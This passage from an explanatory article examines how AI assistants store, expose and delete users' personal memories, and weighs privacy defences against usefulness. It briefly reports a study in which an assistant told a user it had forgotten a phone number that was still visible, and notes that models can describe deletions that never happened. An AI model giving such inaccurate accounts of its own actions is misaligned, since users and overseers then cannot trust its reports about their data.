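Embeddings are easy to overlook because nobody can read them directly, but anyone who obtained a leftover embedding and had access to the same embedding model could test guesses against it. The embedding of "takes sertraline" would be much closer to the embedding of Dana's note than the embedding of "takes ibuprofen" would be. A provider that deletes the text therefore needs to delete its embedding too.

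If the assistant named the drug when it booked a doctor's appointment, the booking company has its own copy of that information, which the user can't view or delete through ChatGPT's settings. Disconnecting an app only stops future access, and past chats that used the app's content remain unchanged.

Users also can't control backups or legal orders. OpenAI's memory page doesn't mention backups. The 2025 order in the New York Times case showed that a court can override deletions. Anthropic says it may keep content that its safety systems have flagged or that the law requires it to keep.

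Even with memory off, OpenAI still allows limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Turning memory off also doesn't stop training, which has a separate setting, so Tech Times advises people who want neither to change both settings. Dana can't withdraw a model that OpenAI has already trained on her chat.

### Whether people find and use the controls

Memory controls help only people who find them. Xu and colleagues gave 15 people a prototype assistant that already held 12 memories and eight past conversations. Each person sent a message modelled on something they had once wanted an AI not to remember, and could then try to keep it out of memory in any way they chose. Only three found the memory page. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation. The other three tried something else or did nothing the researchers could classify.

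Because the sample was so small, the true share of people who would find the page could be from about 4 to 48 percent. The interface was also unfamiliar, and all the participants had previously wanted an AI to forget something, so they may have been more motivated than most. Asking the assistant to forget is also reasonable, since ChatGPT and Claude both accept such requests, though the original chat remains.

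One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number, received a confirmation, and then asked for the number as a test. The assistant said it didn't remember it, but the number was still visible further up the chat. "I don't believe it," the participant said. Xu and colleagues conclude that proof of deletion should come from the system's own records rather than from the model, which can plausibly describe a deletion that never happened.

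The same researchers surveyed 146 people about 179 occasions when they had wanted an AI to forget something. They recruited only people who had had this experience, so the survey can't show how common it is. Some respondents hadn't realised that the assistant was storing anything. Others had done nothing because they didn't know what would work, and others had deleted information repeatedly but still weren't sure it was gone.

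Several users had shared more than they meant to while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. A temporary chat is little help to someone in that state, because they have to choose it before they start. When the assistant saves notes during the conversation, users have even less time to reconsider. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* observes that Claude's new design removes the pause at the end of a chat, when a user might have decided that the chat wasn't worth keeping.

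*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews in Chinese with 18 people about how they thought assistants remembered things and what they wanted from the assistants. Xu and colleagues cite it as one of the studies in which users asked for more transparency and finer control. They also cite work suggesting that users often misunderstand what deleting their data does.

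The controls are fairly common. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reviewed 87 chatbot apps and identified nine types of privacy control, including a switch for memory. But users may have little reason to look for them. Zaman and Hoque quote OpenAI's memory page from around February 2026 as saying "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". At the time, ChatGPT was writing nearly all the notes unprompted. The page no longer includes that sentence. Garimella found his spouse's name, his child's age and his medications in his memory file. He points out that users can delete such notes, "but only if you know to look".

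No published study seems to show what share of ordinary ChatGPT users have ever opened the memory page. OpenAI could presumably count them.

### Choosing before anything is saved

Xu and colleagues built a different kind of control, called FENCE. It has 15 categories of information that the assistant shouldn't remember, such as health, family or emotional vulnerability. All are protected by default, and the user can choose which ones stay protected. When a message falls into a protected category, the software keeps the whole conversation out of memory and displays the reason. The user can override this for any chat.

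The same 15 people tried FENCE and the ordinary controls, in varying order. Twelve found FENCE's handling of memory easier to understand, and ten trusted it more. It didn't clearly reduce mental effort, perhaps because people still had to choose categories and decide about exceptions. These are first impressions of a prototype, collected by its developers.

FENCE depends on software recognising what a message is about. The prototype's model, Qwen3.5-9B, found 82 percent of the category labels that researchers had assigned to test messages, and about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94 percent, with a similar share of wrong labels. Wrong labels are easier to put right than missed ones, because a user can add a fact back to memory more easily than they can be sure of having removed one. But one participant pointed out that excluding a whole conversation is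 clumsy when it has been running for months, because a single sensitive remark would keep everything else in it out of memory too.

### What the companies can say in reply

The companies can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that assistant memory is more open than an ordinary advertising profile. Dana can read her summary in plain language and change it, which she can't do with a record an advertising company builds from her chat titles. Garimella could study more than 12,000 notes only because ChatGPT users could download them. An incomplete memory page is better than none, and people can criticize the memory summary partly because OpenAI openly describes its limits.

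But an advertising profile is a low standard for judging a memory store that may contain a person's medications and that an agent can act on. The argument from exports is also weaker now, because ChatGPT's ordinary download apparently no longer includes memories. Anthropic says Claude's exports include all memory data, which someone could check in an afternoon using a test account with a few known memories.

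### Comparing the summary with other evidence

Researchers could do a fuller check by combining methods already in use. They could create test accounts and mention invented facts that a model would be unlikely to guess, as Jarin and colleagues did. From each account, they would then collect the memory summary, the company's reply to a legal request for access, and the assistant's answers to a question about each fact. S is the set of facts in the summary, L is the set in the legal reply, and A is the set the assistant states correctly.

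The summary is incomplete if it omits facts that appear in the legal reply or that the assistant states. It would be more serious if the assistant stated facts missing from the company's legal reply, which is supposed to be nearly complete. If the researchers planted 100 facts and the assistant stated 80, including 15 missing from the legal reply, at least 15 facts would be stored somewhere the reply didn't cover. The number could be higher, because the assistant may not retrieve everything it has.

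ChatGPT can answer from old chats as well as from memory, so an answer might come from a conversation that the reply to the legal request did include. Deleting the chats first would avoid this but might change the summary. The researchers could use two matching accounts and delete the chats in only one. They could then delete selected facts in both accounts, wait at least 30 days, and repeat the questions and the legal request.

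No one seems to have published such a comparison for ChatGPT's 2026 memory. Ma and colleagues could compare stored facts with retrieved ones because they ran the memory systems themselves and could read every record. OpenAI has the same access to ChatGPT's memory and could publish what share of stored facts appears in its summary.

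## How much an assistant can forget and still be useful

Even if deletion worked perfectly, someone would have to decide what to delete. The argument for storing less assumes that an assistant could lose most of its notes without becoming much less useful, and the legal argument about necessity depends on whether that is true.

### One booking, fact by fact

Suppose Dana is also allergic to peanuts, and asks her dot to book dinner for four on Friday.

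| Fact | Does the booking depend on it? | Who has to receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, four people | Yes, and it is in the request | The assistant and the restaurant |
| Peanut allergy | Yes | The assistant and the restaurant |
| A name and phone number | Usually | The restaurant |
| Home neighbourhood | No, but it saves a question | The assistant |
| Preference for light dinners | No, but it may improve the choice | The assistant |
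| Sertraline, job search | No | Nobody |

Even the allergy doesn't have to be stored, because the assistant could ask about allergies before every booking. Storing it spares Dana from answering the same question each time and protects her if nobody thinks to ask.

*Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an assistant running on the user's own device remembers facts when it is short of space. In each of 100 conversations written for the test, a user mentions two important facts, such as a drug allergy and an emergency contact, in passing among requests for reminders and shopping lists. A small model recalled 97 percent of these facts when it kept its whole cache, the processed form of the conversation that a model holds while running. When software cut the cache to a fifth of its size before the final question arrived, recall fell to 1 percent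 or less with every method tested. With the best method, the model recalled 43 percent of the facts with two-fifths of the cache and 80 percent with three-fifths. Such cuts had looked harmless in earlier tests because the software already had the question when it selected what to discard.

A separate list of lasting facts, written by the same model, preserved the allergy in 51 percent of cases. When the assistant forgot something, it asked the user for it in 196 of 198 failures, and it never invented a different drug or contact. These results may understate the harm of forgetting, because each test ended with a question about the missing fact, which is a strong hint to ask. If a user only requested a restaurant table for Friday, an assistant with no record of an allergy might book it without asking about one.

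### Answers with full, reduced and no memory

A few experiments have compared answer quality across different amounts of memory. *ColaBench* (2026) has 349 tasks that require the assistant to recover the user's circumstances and look up outside information. *AdaMem* (2026) tests a system that learns what to store, and *Reglos* (2026) tests a personal memory agent. Both also report how well a model does when it reads the user's history directly.

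| Test | No memory | With a memory system | Reading the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColaBench | 7% | 80–86% | not given |
| AdaMem | not given | 84% | 96–97% |
| Reglos | not given | 68% | 49% |

The ColaBench result is nearly true by construction, since a model can't do a task that depends on personal facts without those facts. The AdaMem result is more informative. AdaMem stored 9 percent fewer items than Mem0 and still answered more questions correctly, 84 percent against 80. An ideal memory, used as a reference point, scored about 96 percent, less than a point below the full history. Well-chosen notes can therefore be nearly as good as keeping everything, but AdaMem still scores about 12 points below the ideal memory.

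By contrast, Reglos outscored a model that read the history itself, though the comparison is a little unfair because that model saw only the newest 400,000 characters and may have missed some of the facts. When the researchers also gave it Reglos's instructions on how to use memory, its score rose to 56 percent, so the instructions accounted for about a third of the gap.

Extra memories can also do harm. In *SaliMory* (2026), a model given every memory instead of a filtered profile attempted more personalisation, and its wrong recommendations rose from 8.3 to 29.6 percent. *PRAGMA* (2026) likewise describes cases where fewer, better-structured memories led to more complete answers.

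These results mostly support putting less into the context window, which is different from storing less. SaliMory filters memories only when a question arrives, so the larger store remains. AdaMem shrank the store, but only by 9 percent. None of these experiments tested the drastic reductions that Privacy International and EFF would probably want.

### Before anything is stored

Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield alongside their audit. It uses a model to rewrite the user's query, before the assistant reads it, so that it no longer sounds personal. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" ChatGPT can still answer, but it has less to save that a thief or a court could later obtain.

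The researchers tested the rewriting on about 36 queries that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. GPT-4o judged the new version less revealing about the user in 94 percent of cases when the rewriting model was fine-tuned, and in every case when it had only been shown examples. This is a fairly weak test, because the new version only had to reveal less than the original, and 36 queries is a small sample.

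To measure how rewriting the queries affected the replies, the researchers compared the meaning of each new reply with that of the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. Replies to the rewritten queries averaged 0.57 and 0.63. Sending the original query without its earlier conversation gave 0.79, so the rewriting seems to have changed the replies further. Two of the researchers still judged that 87 to 91 percent of the rewritten queries had kept their usefulness.

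The user's account would still contain a question about quitting cannabis, and a background process could infer that the user takes it. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which people described themselves and could still infer a good deal about them. The shield would also work badly for Dana's allergy. She could ask which restaurants are safe for people who can't eat peanuts, but the assistant would have no record of her allergy next time.

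A write filter lets the assistant read everything but limits what it stores. According to *What is the Memories feature?*, Mistral's assistant, Vibe, remembers only what users explicitly tell it and is not designed to recall what they imply. That rule would still let it store a user's explicit mention of sertraline, though it would exclude a guess that the user likes Nirvana.

Stricter filters risk losing something important. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the right strictness depends on the job, since missing a drug allergy is unacceptable for a medical agent but tolerable for a casual chatbot. In Reglos, 16 percent of the 159 wrong answers the researchers traced occurred because the system never saved something the user had stated. But filters can also help. In *SaliMory*, the share of well-personalised answers rose from 22 to 41 percent when the researchers removed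 vague entries.

### Expiry dates

Giving stored facts an expiry date limits what a thief or a court can obtain, and it also stops old facts from misleading the assistant. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) contrasts a memory that the user ate a bagel for breakfast, which is out of date the next day, with a memory that the user works as a teacher, which may stay relevant for years.

Consumer products mostly apply one deletion deadline to everything. Siri users in iOS 27 can keep conversations for 30 days, a year or forever, according to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything*. Google lets Gemini users opt in to deleting their activity after 3, 18 or 36 months, according to EMARKETER's *Siri’s privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage*. If Dana had mentioned her allergy only in a chat, a 30-day limit would delete it along with last month's train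 times. The allergy needs a much longer deadline, so a person or a model has to sort the facts first.

An assistant wouldn't need to delete anything if accuracy were the only aim. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a system, RD-Forget, that keeps every observation. For each question, a model picks out the relevant facts and sorts them into slots, such as "Dana's employer". A newer fact in a slot suppresses the older one, unless the question is about the past. Without this suppression, accuracy fell from 92 to 69 percent on one set of questions, from 94 to 60 on another and from 74 to 51 on a third. A provider could therefore give up-to-date answers while keeping a permanent archive, and only privacy gives it a reason to delete that archive.

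Deleting or expiring one record may not remove the secret in it, because ordinary messages can still reveal it together, as in the MemJoin tests. *MemCut* (2026) tests this with 456 hand-designed secrets. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a user's location could still be inferred from two later messages after the two that disclosed it were removed. Setting a deadline to remove all old records from a period together would avoid some of this, but would also remove the useful ones.

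### Separate, local and encrypted stores

Keeping memories in a separate store for each project limits how much one mistake or attack can expose. OpenAI offers this for ChatGPT projects. Help Net Security's *Proton expands Lumo AI assistant with encrypted, project-based workspaces* reports that Proton's assistant Lumo gives each project its own encrypted space. An attacker who plants an instruction in Dana's job-search project should be unable to collect medical notes from another project. But an allergy recorded in her meals project would be missing from her travel project unless she repeated it there. Neither company seems to have published how much this separation affects the assistant's answers.

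*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps sensitive values on the user's device. Before a message goes to the cloud, a small model on the device replaces each private detail it finds with a label that shows its type, such as EMAIL_1. The cloud service builds its memory from the labelled messages, and the device puts the real values back into the reply. A thief or a court that obtained the cloud store would mostly get labels instead of the real values.

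Across three memory systems and two sets of questions, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, while blanking out the same details lowered it by 8 to 42 points. The result depends heavily on finding the right details. When GPT-5.2 replaced the specially trained model as the detector, one system's accuracy fell by 36 points. Even the best detector missed some details in conversations dense with private information.

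Labels also work better for some facts than others. An assistant can copy a phone number into a form without sending the number to a cloud model, but the model can't choose a suitable restaurant unless its input specifies that the allergy is to peanuts. Dana could leave health details unmasked, but the cloud would then store them.

Encryption can protect data on a company's servers from anyone without the key. IBTimes UK's *Go Ahead, Tell It Everything* describes Confer, an assistant that Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike designed so that even its operator can't read conversations. Other services encrypt only the stored copy. PayPerQ, a small AI service, can hold users' synced memory in a form it can't read, but says the saved facts still go to the model's provider with each message. Encrypted storage also doesn't protect against a planted instruction, because the application has to decrypt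 the notes before the model can use them.

### Deciding at the moment of use

The mildest change at this stage is to rearrange the memories. Hannoon and colleagues kept every memory in the context window but sorted them under headings such as health and employment. With eleven fixed headings, cross-domain leakage fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points across seven models. When the sorting model could add its own headings, such as family, leakage fell by 8.8 points but was still about 47 percent.

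Grouping the notes did not make the assistant less useful. Failures to use a helpful note fell slightly, from 23.3 to 20.7 percent. Filtering notes by closeness in meaning again discarded too much, and raised those failures to 71 percent. Grouping is therefore worth doing, but it gives little protection against an attacker, because the model still receives every note. The tests used at most 16 notes per case, and real stores can be far larger.

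An audience check keeps some notes out altogether. In the design described in *Authorization Before Context*, each note carries its audience A, the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. If V is the set of people in the current conversation, the note may enter the context window only if

V ⊆ A

which means that everyone now present was also there when the assistant learned the fact. If the system can't tell who is present, it admits only public information. In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context. That follows from the rule itself, so the test mainly checks that the software applies it correctly.

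The check would stop Dana's dot from mentioning sertraline in a conversation with a recruiter. It would also stop the dot from telling a restaurant about her peanut allergy, because the restaurant wasn't there when she mentioned it. This overblocking is a deliberate tradeoff, and Dana would have to tell the restaurant herself. When she is alone with the dot, the check allows everything into the chat, even if a web page has planted an instruction there.

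This method handles prose summaries poorly. A summary that blends facts from several conversations has no single audience, so the system withholds it from everyone except the owner. The profile that ChatGPT's background process writes would have the same problem.

In *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2026) describe SP-Mem, a system that keeps exact private values in a protected store and puts vaguer versions in the memory it searches. A dinner recommendation requires the user's tastes but not their home address, so the address stays in the protected store. If a task requires an exact value, the assistant asks the user's permission before using it.

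The researchers tested this with 100 invented users. In tasks that needed only preferences, a model with the full history exposed an exact private value in 16 percent of replies, compared with 0.33 percent for SP-Mem. A judging model rated SP-Mem's replies at least as good as the full-history replies at personalisation in 72 to 86 percent of comparisons, and at completing the task in 45 to 71 percent, so the full history still gave better task results fairly often. SP-Mem also failed to ask permission in 8 to 16 percent of the cases where it should have.

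A permission step like this could also limit what tools receive. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) concludes that memory protection has to cover both access to the store and the details an agent sends to tools. In Dana's case, the booking service would get only the time, the number of guests, a name, a phone number and the allergy. A second model could check the outgoing message against that list, although a similar filter that Yang and colleagues tested led to more refusals in legitimate writing tasks.

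Facts that enter the context window can still leave the faint traces that Fairoze and colleagues measured. *DP-MemView* (2026) limits these traces with differential privacy, which mathematically bounds how much one protected fact can influence the output. In the standard form of differential privacy, changing the fact can multiply the probability of any set of replies by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 1 for the whole series of replies, an attacker's odds can rise by a factor of at most 2.7, so a 5 percent suspicion that someone is ill could become at most 12.5 percent.

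This works for facts that should have little effect on the answers, such as Dana's medication when the task is a work email. It can't work for her allergy when she asks for a restaurant, because the allergy has to change the answer.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have measured how much worse an assistant becomes on ordinary people's real requests as its store shrinks. The benchmarks contain questions chosen because they need memory. If s is the share of all requests that do, the average loss from having no memory is roughly

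s × (accuracy with memory − accuracy without it)

In ColaBench, the best system's accuracy was 80 points higher than the accuracy without memory. If 5% of an assistant's requests were like ColaBench's, forgetting everything would lower its overall accuracy by about 4 points. If 40% were, the loss would be 32 points. OpenAI could presumably estimate that share from its own logs.

Outside researchers could recruit volunteers and have an assistant answer each of their real requests five times, once each with a full store, a store without sensitive facts, only notes from the last 30 days, only notes the user had asked for, and no memory. The volunteers would compare the answers two at a time and choose the one they preferred, without knowing which store had produced it. The researchers would count the extra questions the assistant had to ask, then run the same extraction attack on each store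 and count the sensitive facts extracted.

With n independent comparisons, the margin of error on the share preferring one answer is at most about 1/√n, or 2 percentage points for 2,500 comparisons. Requests from the same person are not independent, so the study would need many volunteers as well as many requests.

That would still be far too small to catch rare, serious mistakes. If a forgotten allergy caused a dangerous recommendation once in 10,000 requests, 2,500 requests would probably include no such case. The researchers would have to test such facts separately, by planting allergies in invented profiles and asking for restaurant recommendations without mentioning the allergies.
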